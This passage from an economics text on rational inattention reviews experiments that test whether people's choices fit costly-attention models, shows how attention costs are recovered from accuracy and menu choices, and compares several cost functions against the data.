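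The table gives the share of students who did not significantly violate each condition.

| What varied | Students | NIAS | NIAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the prize | 46 | All but one | 83% |
| Options on the menu | 44 or 45 (the paper gives both) | 91% | 65% |
| Which states mattered | 24 | 92% | 79% |

### How much a pass is worth

These pass rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because a student fails only if she violates a condition by more than chance would explain, and with only 50 answers per problem, chance can explain fairly large violations. If her true accuracy is about 70 percent, her score over 50 questions will typically be off by six or seven percentage points, and the difference between her scores at two prizes by about nine. A student whose true accuracy fell from 75 to 70 percent as the prize rose would usually pass. Caplin and Dean therefore also calculated how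 much money each student lost through her violations. The losses were small, and far below those of simulated students who chose at random.

Dean and Neligh (2017), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, ran similar experiments with a better method of payment. Participants earned points, each of which raised their chance of winning a fixed sum by one percentage point. Under expected utility theory, 40 such points are worth eight times as much as 5, which need not be true of dollars. Adding an option again made an existing one more popular. When only the prize varied, 81 percent of participants showed no significant violation of either condition, but Dean and Neligh call this setting "admittedly undemanding", and even someone who scored 60 percent whatever the prize would pass.

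Pooling different people's choices makes the test weaker still. Suppose half the participants improve from 60 to 80 percent accuracy as the prize rises, and the other half decline from 75 to 65. Average accuracy rises from 67.5 to 72.5 percent, so the pooled data pass even though half the participants fail. If everyone has the same payoffs and faces each problem equally often, the pooled data satisfy NIAS and NIAC whenever every individual does, because merging records discards information and so can only lower the value of swapping. Under those conditions, a failure in the pooled data means that at least one individual fails, but a pass is little evidence about any particular person.

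The test also requires a person's attention cost to stay the same throughout the experiment. If a student is tired by the time she reaches the $30 questions, her accuracy may fall even though she is choosing optimally at every moment, and she will fail NIAC. Practice can instead raise her accuracy, which would look like a response to the prize. Caplin and Dean put the four problems in random order, which balances out these effects across students but not within any one student's results. Tiredness within a single decision is not a problem, since their version for step-by-step learning can allow costs to depend on earlier effort.

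Nor does a pass support any particular cost function, and the Shannon cost in particular does badly on the same data. An accuracy of 62 percent at $2 would imply a unit cost of

$$\lambda = \frac{2}{\ln(0.62/0.38)} \approx 4.1$$

if utility is proportional to money. At $30 the Shannon formula then predicts an accuracy of 99.9 percent, whereas the students reached 77. The gap might partly reflect how people value money or how much they differ from one another, but Dean and Neligh, who paid in chances of winning and also looked at individuals, likewise found that most people respond less to incentives than the Shannon cost implies. They point out another gap in the test. The cost may depend on the prior in any way at all, so NIAC places no restriction on how attention changes when the prior does.

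### Stricter tests

A hard limit on attention implies a stricter condition than NIAC. If people can use any attention strategy within the limit at no cost, then using the attention from one problem in another should never raise their payoff, so $G_i(i)\ge G_i(j)$ for every pair of problems. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, prove that this condition holds exactly when some fixed set of attention strategies can explain the data. In Dean and Neligh's experiment, participants were right 67 percent of the time for 5 points and 71 percent for 40. They would have earned about 0.2 points more in the 5-point problem with the attention they gave to the 40-point problem, so a fixed limit cannot explain their choices. Their choices still satisfy NIAC, because using the 5-point attention in the 40-point problem would have lowered their earnings by more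 than 1.5 points, which outweighs the 0.2-point gain.

Caplin and colleagues also applied the condition to two other experiments. Dewan and Neligh had asked people how many dots were on a screen, from 38 to 42, and the results strongly reject a fixed limit. But when the same participants judged whether an angle measured 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 degrees, their accuracy hardly changed with the stakes. Recounting dots will correct a mistake, while staring longer at an angle may not, so a fixed limit could be a reasonable model for some tasks.

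The other experiment, by Caplin, Csaba, Leahy and Nov, shows that chance variation can decide the result when the test is applied literally. Participants judged whether a screen held more seven-sided or nine-sided shapes. Accuracy mostly rose with the reward but fell from 69 percent at 16 points to 68 percent at 32, so the pooled estimates fail NIAC. Each person answered only three questions at 16 points and two at 32, and chance could easily produce a drop that small.

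*Attention and Social Learning* (2026) tests a narrower class of attention costs, those that are posterior-separable. Participants examined a grid of coloured balls, guessed, and then saw a peer's answer. With such costs, anyone who has paid attention to the grid should stick to her guess, but some people who had spent at least ten seconds on it switched. Other attention costs can explain this more easily. For example, a person might lose her place while counting and follow the peer instead of starting again. Among participants who switched, the share who had spent substantial time on the grid fell from 53 percent in the first five rounds to 36 percent in the last five. This may mean that people were looking at the grid less by then, and NIAC cannot allow for that kind of drift.

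### Whether people buy the right help

All of these experiments fix how hard it is to pay attention. In daily life people also influence that themselves, for instance by setting reminders or paying an adviser. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, tested whether people value such aids correctly. Suppose a person earns $r$ if she completes a task, and that completing it with probability $q$ costs her $K_0(q)$ without the aid and $K_1(q)$ with it. Her best net payoff is

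$$V_j(r)=\max_q\,[\,rq-K_j(q)\,],$$

where $j$ is 1 with the aid and 0 without. If the reward rises by a small amount, $V_j$ rises by that amount times $q_j$, her probability of success, because adjusting her effort makes only a negligible further difference. The most she should pay for the aid, $W=V_1-V_0$, therefore satisfies

$$\frac{dW}{dr}=q_1(r)-q_0(r).$$

If reminders raise her chance of success by 10 percentage points, each extra dollar of reward should raise what she will pay for them by about 10 cents. Like NIAC, this prediction doesn't require a formula for the attention cost. It is about how the amount she will pay changes with the reward. The amount alone is weak evidence, since she may turn down a useful reminder simply because she finds the emails annoying.

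In one of their experiments, 2,306 online workers could earn a bonus for completing a survey between two days and six weeks later, and said how much they would pay for three reminder emails. In another, 1,465 people judged whether most of the 100 sums on a screen were correct, and said how much they would pay for an easier version, with either 10 sums or a much clearer majority. The table shows how much these amounts should have risen with each extra dollar of reward, and how much they did.

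| Aid | Predicted rise | Observed rise |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders, bonus of $3 or $4 | $0.29 | $0.07 |
| Reminders, bonus of $11 or $12 | $0.16 | $0.02 |
| Fewer sums | $0.19 | $0.10 |
| Clearer majority | $0.26 | −$0.01 |

Bronchetti and colleagues estimate that people underestimated the effect of the reminders by 84 percent. Experience did not correct this error. In a second round of sums, the observed rise was $0.03 for both aids. The fall for the shorter task came mainly from people who had learned that they did no worse on the long version in the first round and seem to have read too much into a few lucky answers. In a field experiment with 1,373 students and alumni on an online coding course, larger rewards for finishing lessons also increased the use of a planning tool by less than the theory predicts, but the estimates were too imprecise to reject optimal choice.

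These findings are compatible with the high pass rates for NIAS and NIAC, because a person can respond sensibly to rewards within a task and still misjudge how much easier the task could be. Bronchetti and colleagues note that a whole group could also undervalue an aid without being systematically biased, because people might be uncertain about something that affects everyone alike, such as how well reminders work in general. But if people do misjudge their attention costs, they may also choose how closely to look based on those mistaken costs. An analyst who inferred costs from their choices would then recover the costs they expected, which could differ from the actual costs.

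## Measuring attention costs when payoffs are known

If a person's choices satisfy NIAS and NIAC, at least one attention cost explains them, and usually many do. An experimenter who has set the payoffs can narrow down the possibilities, because he can calculate how much more or less the person would have earned from each way of paying attention that she turned down.

### Bounds from a few prizes

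In the red-ball experiment by Caplin and Dean, students guessed right 62 percent of the time for a $2 prize and 77 percent of the time for a $30 prize. We can treat them as one person whose utility is proportional to money. For $2, she could have worked harder and reached 77 percent, which would have earned her another $0.30 on average. She didn't, so the extra accuracy must cost at least $0.30. For $30, the same improvement was worth $4.50 and she made it, so it must cost at most $4.50.

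The same reasoning works for any two decision problems $i$ and $j$. Let $K_i$ be the cost of the attention strategy she used in problem $i$, and let $G_i(j)$ again be the payoff she could get in problem $i$ with the strategy from problem $j$. Then

$$G_i(j)-G_i(i)\;\le\;K_j-K_i\;\le\;G_j(j)-G_j(i).$$

The range from $0.30 to $4.50 is wide because the two prizes are far apart. The students also played for $10 and $20. Across all four prizes, they were right 75 percent of the time when there were 49 red balls and 62 percent of the time when there were 51, or about 68.5 percent on average. Their accuracy at $10 and $20 must therefore have averaged about 67.5 percent. If it was 67.5 percent at both, we can bound the cost of each step from one prize to the next and add up the bounds.

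| Rise in accuracy | Prize at which she declined it | Prize at which she chose it | Least extra cost | Most extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% to 67.5% | $2 | $10 | $0.11 | $0.55 |
| 67.5% to 77% | $20 | $30 | $1.90 | $2.85 |
| 62% to 77% | | | $2.01 | $3.40 |

Two intermediate prizes reduce the width of the range from $4.20 to $1.39. Caplin and Dean show that such a chain can run through any decision problems with the same prior, even if their menus differ. Each chain between two strategies gives a valid pair of bounds, so the observer can use the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound he finds.

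The bounds so far are on differences in cost. To bound the cost itself, we need a strategy whose cost we know, usually guessing, which takes no attention and is right half the time. If guessing is free, an accuracy of 62 percent costs at most $0.24, because that is how much more it earned her on average than guessing would have when a correct answer paid $2. Combining this with the bounds in the table puts the cost of 77 percent accuracy between $2.01 and $3.64.

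These figures are based on her observed accuracies, which may differ from her true ones. If her true accuracy for $30 were 78 percent, the upper bound would rise by 30 cents. The figures also assume that $30 is worth fifteen times as much to her as $2. If it is worth less than that, the upper bounds are too high.

### From bounds to a curve

At each step of a chain, the gap between the bounds equals the rise in the prize times the rise in accuracy. If an experimenter offered every whole-dollar prize from $2 to $30, the gaps would add up to only 15 cents. If the prizes varied continuously, the gaps would vanish and the experimenter could measure the cost exactly. *Rational Inattention, Competitive Supply, and Psychometrics* (Caplin, Csaba and colleagues, 2018) turns this into a general method.

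Let $p(r)$ be a person's accuracy when a right guess is worth $r$, and let $V(r)$ be her expected payoff minus her attention cost. If $r$ rises slightly, $V$ rises at the rate $p(r)$, for the same reason as in the test of reminders by Bronchetti and colleagues. If nothing is at stake and inattention is free, she can do no better than zero, so $V(0)=0$. Adding up the increases from there gives $V(r)=\int_0^r p(t)\,dt$. Her attention cost is the difference between what she earns and what she keeps:

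$$\text{cost of accuracy } p(r) \;=\; r\,p(r)-\int_0^r p(t)\,dt.$$

Economists use the same calculation to recover a competitive firm's costs from its supply curve. The firm expands output until the last unit costs as much as it sells for, so the supply curve shows the marginal cost at every level of output, and adding up marginal costs gives the total. Here the stake corresponds to the price, accuracy to output, $r\,p(r)$ to revenue, and the integral to profit. The calculation works for the firm only if its technology stays the same when the price changes. Likewise, it works for a person only if a given accuracy costs her the same whatever the stake, which would not be true if she gets flustered when $30 depends on her answer.

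The whole curve matters because two people can be equally accurate at very different costs. Suppose both are right 80 percent of the time when a correct answer pays $10. The first was already right 80 percent of the time for a few cents, so her cost is close to zero. The second person's accuracy rises in a straight line from 50 percent with no reward to 80 percent at $10. She earns $8 on average, and the integral of her accuracy from $0 to $10 is $6.50, so her attention costs $1.50.

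The tenant from the first section provides a check on the formula. She thinks either tariff equally likely to be the cheaper one, and under the Shannon cost her accuracy is $p(r)=e^{r/\lambda}/(1+e^{r/\lambda})$. The integral is then $\lambda\ln[(1+e^{r/\lambda})/2]$, and a little algebra turns the formula into

$$\lambda\,[\ln 2-H(p)],$$

which is exactly the Shannon cost. With a stake of 10 and $\lambda=9.1$ she earns 7.5 and the integral is 6.31, which leaves the attention cost of 1.19 found earlier. An observer could have computed this figure from her accuracy alone, without knowing that her cost had the Shannon form.

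Dewan and Neligh found a version of this formula for guessing tasks, and Caplin and colleagues extend it to any decision problem. They multiply all the payoffs by $r$, observe a person's choices, and calculate her expected payoff from those choices at the original payoffs. This expected payoff, which rises only if she chooses better, replaces accuracy in the formula. An experimenter can scale payoffs by changing the probability that a prize is paid out, and an employer can do it by inspecting a larger or smaller share of the work.

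The formula still holds if accuracy jumps, but the data then give only bounds on the cost of the accuracy levels in between. Suppose a student guesses for any prize below $8 and counts every ball for any larger prize. At $10 she earns $10 and the integral is $6, so counting costs her $4. But an observer learns only that 75 percent accuracy would have cost her at least $2, since otherwise she would have chosen it for a prize of $8.

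### Counting polygons for points

Caplin and colleagues tried their method on 814 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers judged whether a screen held more seven-sided or nine-sided shapes. Each screen had 24 polygons, some of them eight-sided or ten-sided decoys. The numbers of seven-sided and nine-sided shapes always differed by one for one group of workers, and by two, three or six for other groups. The workers each answered 40 questions, worth between 0 and 32 points apiece. A perfect score was 200, and a worker who guessed could expect 100. Each point above 100 added one percentage point to the chance of winning $10.

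About half of the workers answered all 40 questions in less than five minutes and did little better than chance. Caplin and colleagues estimated costs from the other 402. Because the experiment used only seven stakes, they fitted a smooth curve in which the log odds of a right answer rise linearly with log(stake + 1). They then found the stake at which each group would earn 20 points per question on average, and computed the attention cost at that stake. The accuracies with no reward in the table below follow from their estimated coefficients.

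| Difference in shapes | Accuracy with no reward | Stake needed to earn 20 points | Accuracy at that stake | Attention cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 26.4 | 76% | 1.09 |
| 2 | 63% | 24.3 | 82% | 1.08 |
| 3 | 68% | 23.7 | 84% | 0.92 |
| 6 | 75% | 21.8 | 92% | 0.77 |

The costs rise with difficulty, as expected, but are surprisingly small. A point is worth about 10 cents in expected winnings, so even the hardest task cost workers only about 11 cents per question. One reason is that the formula assigns no cost to the accuracy people reach without a reward. On the easiest task, workers answered 75 percent of the unpaid questions correctly, and they spent considerable time on them.

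They may have answered them carefully out of habit, or because they like being right. In the second case, the experimenter does not fully know their payoffs, and the formula will understate their costs. Suppose a right answer gives a worker satisfaction worth 5 points. She then behaves as if every stake were 5 points higher than it is. On the hardest task her accuracy rises by 17 percentage points, so the formula understates her attention cost by about 0.85 points, which is almost as large as the cost it estimates. It also leaves out any cost of reaching the initial 59 percent.

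Response times suggest that the formula measures effort. Across all combinations of difficulty and stake, the correlation between estimated cost and median response time was 0.88, compared with 0.56 between accuracy and response time. Some of this correlation would arise anyway, because people took longer over questions with higher stakes and the formula makes cost rise with the stake.

Leaving out the fast workers raises the average attention cost but lowers the estimated cost of reaching any given accuracy. The formula correctly assigns a cost of zero to someone who guesses at every stake, because she gives the task no attention, so including such people would lower the average. It would also flatten the pooled accuracy curve. Reaching a given accuracy would then take a higher stake, which would raise the estimated cost of that accuracy. The figures in the table therefore describe only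 the workers who were willing to make an effort.

### Assumptions that leave no trace

The absolute figures depend on the assumption that inattention is free. As noted earlier, no choices could refute this assumption, or the assumption that more information costs at least as much as less. Caplin and Dean prove that choices also couldn't refute a third assumption, that a person can toss a coin to decide between two attention strategies at a cost no higher than the average of their costs.

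To see why, suppose that some cost function explains the data, and let $V_i$ be the person's payoff net of cost in problem $i$. Give every strategy $\pi$, whether she used it or not, the new cost

$$K^*(\pi)=\max_i\,[\,G_i(\pi)-V_i\,],$$

where $G_i(\pi)$ is the payoff $\pi$ would earn her in problem $i$. This is the lowest cost at which she would have had no reason to switch to $\pi$ in any of the observed problems. For the strategies she did use, it equals the original cost, so it explains her choices equally well. It also has the properties in question:

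- More information never lowers $G_i$ in any problem, so it never lowers $K^*$.
- Tossing a coin between two strategies earns the average of their payoffs in each problem, and the maximum of these averages cannot exceed the average of the two maxima.
- Subtracting the same constant from the cost of every strategy makes inattention free and does not change any choice.

The constant could be large. A student who dislikes just sitting in front of the screen, whatever she does there, makes the same guesses as one who doesn't mind. To learn whether the experiment was worth her while, an observer has to ask whether she would come back for the same money.

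$K^*$ gives only a lower limit on the cost of a strategy nobody used, but it can rank strategies that we could not otherwise compare. Suppose a student is right 62 percent of the time in each state for a $2 prize. She could instead have used a strategy that is right 95 percent of the time in one state and 35 percent in the other. Neither strategy is more informative, but the second would have earned her 6 cents more on average, so it must cost at least 6 cents more. Caplin and colleagues call such a strategy "revealed more costly".

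### When the cost is not simply subtracted

These calculations all assume that a person subtracts her attention cost from her payoff. *Costly information acquisition* (Chambers, Liu and Rehbeck, 2020) derives tests for other cases, including one in which attention multiplies the payoff by some factor. This would happen if learning delayed a reward by an unknown amount of time and the person valued later rewards less.

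An observer who wrongly assumed that the cost is subtracted from the payoff could then miss it altogether. If each strategy lets the person keep a fixed fraction of her payoff, doubling the prize doubles the value of every strategy, and the best one stays the same. Her accuracy doesn't change with the prize, so the formula for the curve gives a cost of zero, even if the delay costs her half of what she earns. Delay of this kind cannot have been the only cost for Caplin and Dean's students, since their accuracy rose with the prize.

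A multiplicative cost can also explain choices that fail NIAC. In the earlier example, a person was right two thirds of the time in the lopsided problem and three quarters of the time in the even one. Suppose the higher accuracy takes longer, so that she values what she earns with it at eight ninths as much. In the lopsided problem, the higher accuracy is then worth $\tfrac{8}{9}\times 11.25=10$, the same as the lower one. In the even problem, both are worth 6.67. She is indifferent in both problems, so her choices are optimal. A person who fails NIAC may therefore be choosing her attention well, but with a cost that takes a different form.

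### Choices between menus

An observer can also learn about attention costs from choices that people make before they learn anything. Suppose the tenant, who again thinks A and B are equally likely to be the cheaper tariff, can sign for A today or keep the right to choose between them next month, after reading the price sheets. Signing today is worth 5 to her. Keeping the choice is worth 6.31 after attention costs, so she would give up to 1.31 to keep it.

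De Oliveira, Denti and colleagues proved in 2017 that such preferences between menus identify the attention cost. De Oliveira and Mensch (2026), in *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences*, restate their result. If $V(F)$ is the value a person places on menu $F$ before learning, and $G_F(\pi)$ is the payoff that strategy $\pi$ would earn her from it, the cost of $\pi$ is

$$c(\pi)=\sup_F\,[\,G_F(\pi)-V(F)\,].$$

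This is the formula for $K^*$ with every possible menu in place of the few problems an observer saw. Each menu sets a lower limit on the cost, and the highest of these limits is the cost. To find what 75 percent accuracy costs the tenant, we can vary how much she gains from the cheaper tariff. A gain of 5 gives a lower limit of 0.91, a gain of 10 gives 1.19 and a gain of 20 gives 0.35. The highest limit, and therefore the cost, is 1.19, because she would choose 75 percent accuracy for a gain of 10.

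With these data, the observer does not need to know which tariff was cheaper. He doesn't need to know her utilities or prior beforehand either, because her choices between single-option menus, which require no attention, reveal both. Once he fixes the scale of utility, only one cost function fits the data, provided it has the properties that have no observable effect on ordinary choices.

De Oliveira and Mensch also show how menu preferences reveal whether a cost is posterior-separable. They use two conditions:

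- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* if a person is indifferent between two menus and also the options they have in common, she gains nothing from combining the menus.
- *Ignorance equivalence:* for every menu there is a single option, requiring no attention, that she likes exactly as much as the menu and that adds nothing when she can have both.

For the tenant, the single option would be a contract worth 6.31 whichever tariff turns out cheaper. Her preferences satisfy both conditions exactly when her cost is posterior-separable and meets a mild smoothness requirement. A cost that rises sharply with the first bit of learning can violate the first condition. With such a cost, two new options might each be useless alone, because neither justifies starting to learn, but worth having together. *Posterior Separable Cost of Information* (Denti, 2022) provides a test of posterior separability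 for choices made after learning.

Menu preferences are much harder to collect than guesses about coloured balls. The formula covers every possible menu, including ones with enormous gains and losses, so a real experiment can only produce lower limits on attention costs. The participant must also value each menu before she starts learning, so she has to predict how much attention she will give later and how unpleasant that will be. Bronchetti and colleagues found large errors in such judgements.

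An experimenter who collects both kinds of data can check for such errors, because $V(r)$ should rise at the rate $p(r)$. If the gain from being right rises by a dollar, a tenant who will find the cheaper tariff 75 percent of the time should be willing to pay about 75 cents more to face the choice. If she would pay only 60 cents more, she underestimates how accurate she will be.

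## Choosing a cost function: what the experiments show

An experimenter who varies the prize for guessing between two states can learn what each level of accuracy in that task costs, but not what it would cost the same person to be right more often in one state than in the other, to tell five states apart, or to do the task with a different prior. The experimenter needs a formula for the attention cost to predict those costs and to work back from choices to utilities, because each payoff gap equals a difference between slopes of the cost function at the observed choices. Lipnowski and Ravid show how to compute the gaps when the cost function is known and smooth. No experiment covers every stake, menu and prior, so the formula always has to extrapolate beyond the observed choices.

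The Shannon cost makes three predictions that other costs need not share:

- With two equally likely states and a reward $r$ for a right guess, the log odds of being right equal $r/\lambda$, so they double when the stake doubles.
- If the prior changes but stays between the posteriors a person was using, she keeps those posteriors and changes only how often she reaches each one.
- If every option pays the same in one state as in another, she behaves the same in both, however much easier one of them is to recognise.

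### How accuracy responds to the stakes

Under the Shannon cost, a person's accuracy at one stake fixes $\lambda$, and $\lambda$ then fixes her accuracy at every other stake. The average accuracies given earlier for Caplin and Dean's students provide a first test. The 62 percent at $2 implied a $\lambda$ of about 4.1, whereas the 77 percent at $30 implies

$$\lambda=\frac{30}{\ln(0.77/0.23)}\approx 24.8.$$

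The unit cost should have been the same for both prizes, but it comes out six times as high for the larger one. The diminishing value of money is unlikely to explain the difference, since the students would have to value $30 only about as much as $5.

But differences between students could explain the gap. Suppose 23 percent of them had a $\lambda$ of 0.5, the rest had a $\lambda$ of 35, and each followed the Shannon formula exactly. Together they would be right 62 percent of the time for $2 and 77 percent for $30. The calculation also assumes that students were equally accurate in both states. So these averages are only weak evidence that the formula is wrong.

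Dean and Neligh collected better evidence by asking 52 students whether a screen held 49 or 51 red balls. Each student answered 50 times at each of four stakes. The stakes were in points, each worth a one percent chance of winning $40. The table gives the average accuracy and the $\lambda$ it implies.

| Stake in points | Accuracy | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 7 |
| 40 | 71% | 45 |
| 70 | 72.5% | 72 |
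| 95 | 75% | 86 |

The $\lambda$ that best fits all four stakes is 28.8, which implies an accuracy of 54 percent when the stake is 5 points and 96 percent when it is 95. The students' accuracy varied much less with the stakes.

The same failure appears in individual data, where differences between people cannot cause it. Dean and Neligh compared each student's accuracy at pairs of stakes. In 66 of 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly less than the Shannon cost implies, and in 8 it rose significantly more. Twenty-one students departed from the Shannon cost only in the first direction, 4 only in the second, and 21 in neither. The pattern remained when Dean and Neligh dropped everyone who violated NIAS or NIAC, and when they dropped each student's first block of questions, in which accuracy was higher. Some screens may have been harder than others, which would flatten an individual's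 accuracy curve just as differences between people flatten the average. Dean and Neligh think this effect is small, because difficulty should vary little between random arrangements of 100 balls. *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy* describes an earlier experiment in which people also responded less to incentives than the Shannon cost implies.

### New options and new priors

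The Shannon cost does better when the menu changes. Dean and Neligh ran their own version of the experiment with safe, tilted and bold options, asking 28 people 75 questions for each menu. The safe option gave 50 points. The tilted option gave slightly less in the first state and slightly more in the second (for example, 40 and 55), and the bold option gave 100 in the first state and nothing in the second. In the second state, people chose the tilted option 28 percent of the time when the bold option was not on the menu and 56 percent when it was.

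The Shannon formula can produce this jump. If the tilted option pays 40 or 55, anyone with a $\lambda$ above about 10.4 points should ignore it when the only alternative is the safe option. Adding the bold option gives a person with a $\lambda$ of 30 a reason to look at the balls, and as a result she sometimes takes the tilted option. Many other cost functions would also produce a jump, so this experiment is stronger evidence that attention responds to the menu than it is for the Shannon cost in particular.

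To test the prediction about priors, Dean and Neligh asked 54 people to judge whether there were 47 or 53 red balls, for a prize of $10. Participants answered 50 questions at each of four prior probabilities of 47 (50, 60, 75 and 85 percent) and were told which one applied. If someone is 70 percent sure of whichever answer she chooses when the prior is 50 percent, she should still be 70 percent sure when it is 60 percent. At 75 percent, the prior alone makes her more than 70 percent sure of 47, so she should stop looking and always answer 47.

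Most of the people who should have stopped looking did not. Depending on the prior, 27 to 35 percent of them always gave the likelier answer, compared with 0 to 13 percent of those who should have gone on looking. The difference is in the predicted direction, and the test is strict, since one stray answer in 50 counts as a failure. Those who should have gone on looking mostly kept the same posteriors when the prior changed. Dean and Neligh compared average posteriors before and after each change, and only one of the six differences was significant at the 10 percent level. But the groups contained 28, 10 and 8 people, so the comparisons could have missed a sizeable shift.

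### States that look alike

The remaining experiment clearly contradicted the Shannon cost. Twenty-three people, playing for $10, had to say whether the number of red balls was above or below a cut-off. In the narrowest version there were between 47 and 54 red balls, and in the widest between 41 and 60, with every number equally likely. A right answer paid the same at 51 as at 60, so under the Shannon cost people should have been equally accurate at both. Instead, their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each ball further from 50.

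The result depends on the task. In a variant by Dean and Neligh, participants saw a grid of letters in which one letter appeared more often than the rest, and had to say whether that letter came from the earlier or later part of the alphabet. Identifying the letter as M is not obviously harder than identifying it as C. The Shannon prediction was a reasonable approximation in this task.

In many real choices, similar states also have similar payoffs. A tenant loses little by confusing two tariffs whose annual costs differ by a euro, so even the Shannon cost implies she will often confuse them. The ball experiment holds the payoff fixed, so it isolates the effect of appearance, which an analyst would rarely see separately in a market.

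### Costs that rise more steeply

If accuracy responds too weakly to the stakes, the cost of extra accuracy must rise faster than the Shannon cost allows. One remedy is to replace entropy with another function. A posterior-separable cost has the form

$$C=\mathbb{E}[T(\text{posterior})]-T(\text{prior}),$$

where $T$ is any convex function of beliefs. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2022), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, show what this freedom costs. Within this class, the Shannon cost is the only one under which posteriors stay fixed when the prior moves and learning depends on nothing but payoffs. Any other posterior-separable cost must give up one of these properties. Denti's 2022 test, which Mensch and Malik (2024), in *Posterior-Mean Separable Costs of Information Acquisition*, restate, shows whether data fit the class at all. It is a stricter version of NIAC. Instead of passing whole attention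 strategies from one decision problem to another, the observer reallocates individual posteriors, and the total payoff must not rise.

Dean and Neligh use a family called generalised entropy, which adds one parameter, $\rho$. For a guess between two equally likely states, a person with this cost chooses the accuracy $q$ at which

$$r=\frac{\kappa}{\rho-1}\left[(2(1-q))^{1-\rho}-(2q)^{1-\rho}\right].$$

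As $\rho$ approaches 1, the right-hand side becomes $\kappa\ln[q/(1-q)]$, which is the Shannon condition with $\kappa$ in place of $\lambda$. The students' choices imply a $\rho$ of about 13.4. At that value, halving the error rate multiplies the marginal cost of accuracy by more than 5,000, so even a large increase in the stakes raises accuracy only slightly.

The other remedy is to raise the Shannon cost to a power, $C=\kappa I^{\sigma}$, where $I$ is mutual information. Dean and Neligh estimate $\sigma$ at 4.2, so doubling the information acquired multiplies its cost by about 19. Both formulas predict that accuracy rises from about 69 percent for a reward of 5 points to 76 or 77 percent for 95, close to what the students achieved. The two formulas fit this experiment almost equally well, but only generalised entropy predicts that posteriors stay fixed when the prior changes.

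### Costs that depend on which states are alike

Neither remedy makes 51 red balls harder to recognise than 60. Hébert and Woodford (2021) proposed a cost that does. They divide the states into overlapping neighbourhoods $X_1,X_2,\dots$ and charge for information within each:

$$C=\sum_i \mu(X_i)\,\kappa_i\, I_i,$$

where $\mu(X_i)$ is the prior probability of the neighbourhood, $\kappa_i$ its unit cost, and $I_i$ the mutual information a person acquires about which state within it has occurred.

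Dean and Neligh fitted a version with one neighbourhood containing every number of red balls and a small one for each pair of adjacent numbers. If a person answers the same way at 41 and 42, the neighbourhood for that pair adds nothing to her attention cost. Switching abruptly from one answer to the other between 50 and 51 would add a lot, so she changes her answers gradually over several numbers, which is why her accuracy rises with distance from the cut-off.

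The next table compares the fitted costs by the Akaike information criterion, a measure of misfit that adds a penalty for each extra parameter, so lower scores are better. The stakes experiment has only two states, which makes the neighbourhood cost the same as the Shannon cost, so their scores for that experiment are equal.

| Cost | Stakes experiment | Similarity experiment | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
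| Shannon | 372 | 479 | 1,681 |
| Neighbourhood | 372 | 313 | 1,675 |
| Neighbourhood with a power | 41 | 315 | 647 |
| Neighbourhood with generalised entropy | 42 | 315 | 624 |

Adding only neighbourhoods to the cost function barely improves the joint fit, because the same unit costs must fit both experiments, and people's weak response to stakes distorts those costs. A cost function that accounts for both neighbourhoods and the weak response fits far better. However, the joint estimates assume that people value a $40 prize four times as much as a $10 prize.

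Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2023) proposed a different way to build in similarity, the log-likelihood-ratio cost. Lipnowski and Ravid write it as a function of posteriors. In terms of signals $x$ it is

$$C=\sum_{s,s'}\theta(s,s')\sum_x P(x|s)\ln\frac{P(x|s)}{P(x|s')}.$$

The inner sum measures how strongly, on average, the signals a person receives in state $s$ favour $s$ over $s'$. The weight $\theta(s,s')$ is the attention cost per unit of that evidence, and the analyst can set it high for the pair 50 and 51 and low for the pair 41 and 60. The model then has many parameters unless the analyst ties the weights to a measure of distance between states.

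The posterior-mean separable costs that Mensch and Malik study suit decisions in which only the expected value of some quantity matters, such as a bidder's estimate of what an item is worth. The cost of learning then depends only on that expected value. The simplest example is $C=k\,\mathbb{E}[(z-z_0)^2]$, where $z_0$ is the expected value before learning and $z$ the expected value after it. Such costs reduce a belief about many states to a single number, which makes the best attention strategy much easier to find. The quadratic cost would describe the ball task poorly, because learning whether there are 40 or 60 red balls would cost 400 times as much as learning whether there are 50 or 51. Mensch and Malik also give a test for posterior-mean separable costs, in which the observer reallocates posterior means between decision problems.

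Students in Dean and Neligh's experiment needed a stake 19 times as large to raise their accuracy from 67 to 75 percent. Any of these cost functions that implies a similar increase for the same improvement could explain this weak response to stakes. The table gives the increase each one implies.

| Cost | Increase in the stake | Are similar states harder to tell apart? | Do posteriors stay fixed when the prior moves a little? |
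|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 1.6 times | No | Yes |
| Shannon to the power 4.2 | 20 times | No | No |
| Generalised entropy, ρ = 13.4 | 31 times | No | Yes |
| Neighbourhood | 1.6 times | Yes | Yes |
| Log-likelihood ratio, equal weights for the two states | 1.6 times | Yes, if the analyst sets the weights that way | Not in general |
| Squared change in the mean | 1.5 times | No, they are easier | Yes |

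The log-likelihood-ratio cost differs from the Shannon cost mainly near certainty. Raising accuracy from 75 to 99 percent requires a stake about 22 times as large under the log-likelihood-ratio cost, but only about 4 times as large under the Shannon cost. At the accuracies most students reached, switching to the log-likelihood-ratio cost would do almost nothing to account for their weak response to stakes.

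### People who count and people who guess

All of these formulas except the power formula are posterior-separable, and all describe someone who adjusts her attention smoothly. Many people do not. Dewan and Neligh (2020), in *Estimating information cost functions in models of rational inattention*, asked 81 people to say how many dots were on a screen, from 38 to 42, once at every stake from 1 to 100 points. With so many stakes they could see the shape of each person's accuracy curve. Five possible answers also made it easier to tell costs apart. Under the Shannon cost, accuracy with five equally likely answers is

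$$\frac{e^{r/\lambda}}{4+e^{r/\lambda}},$$

which starts at 20 percent, rises slowly, climbs fastest at 50 percent and then levels off. With two answers the slow start disappears, and the curve looks much like the one for a person who receives a normally distributed signal and pays for its precision.

If a person can be right with probability $\underline q$ at no cost, or with probability $\bar q$ at a fixed cost $\kappa$, she chooses the higher accuracy only when the stake exceeds $\kappa/(\bar q-\underline q)$. With a cost of 30 points and accuracies of 30 and 80 percent, she guesses when the stake is below 60 points and counts the dots when it is above 60. A fixed cost is a natural description of counting dots, since a partial count is of little use.

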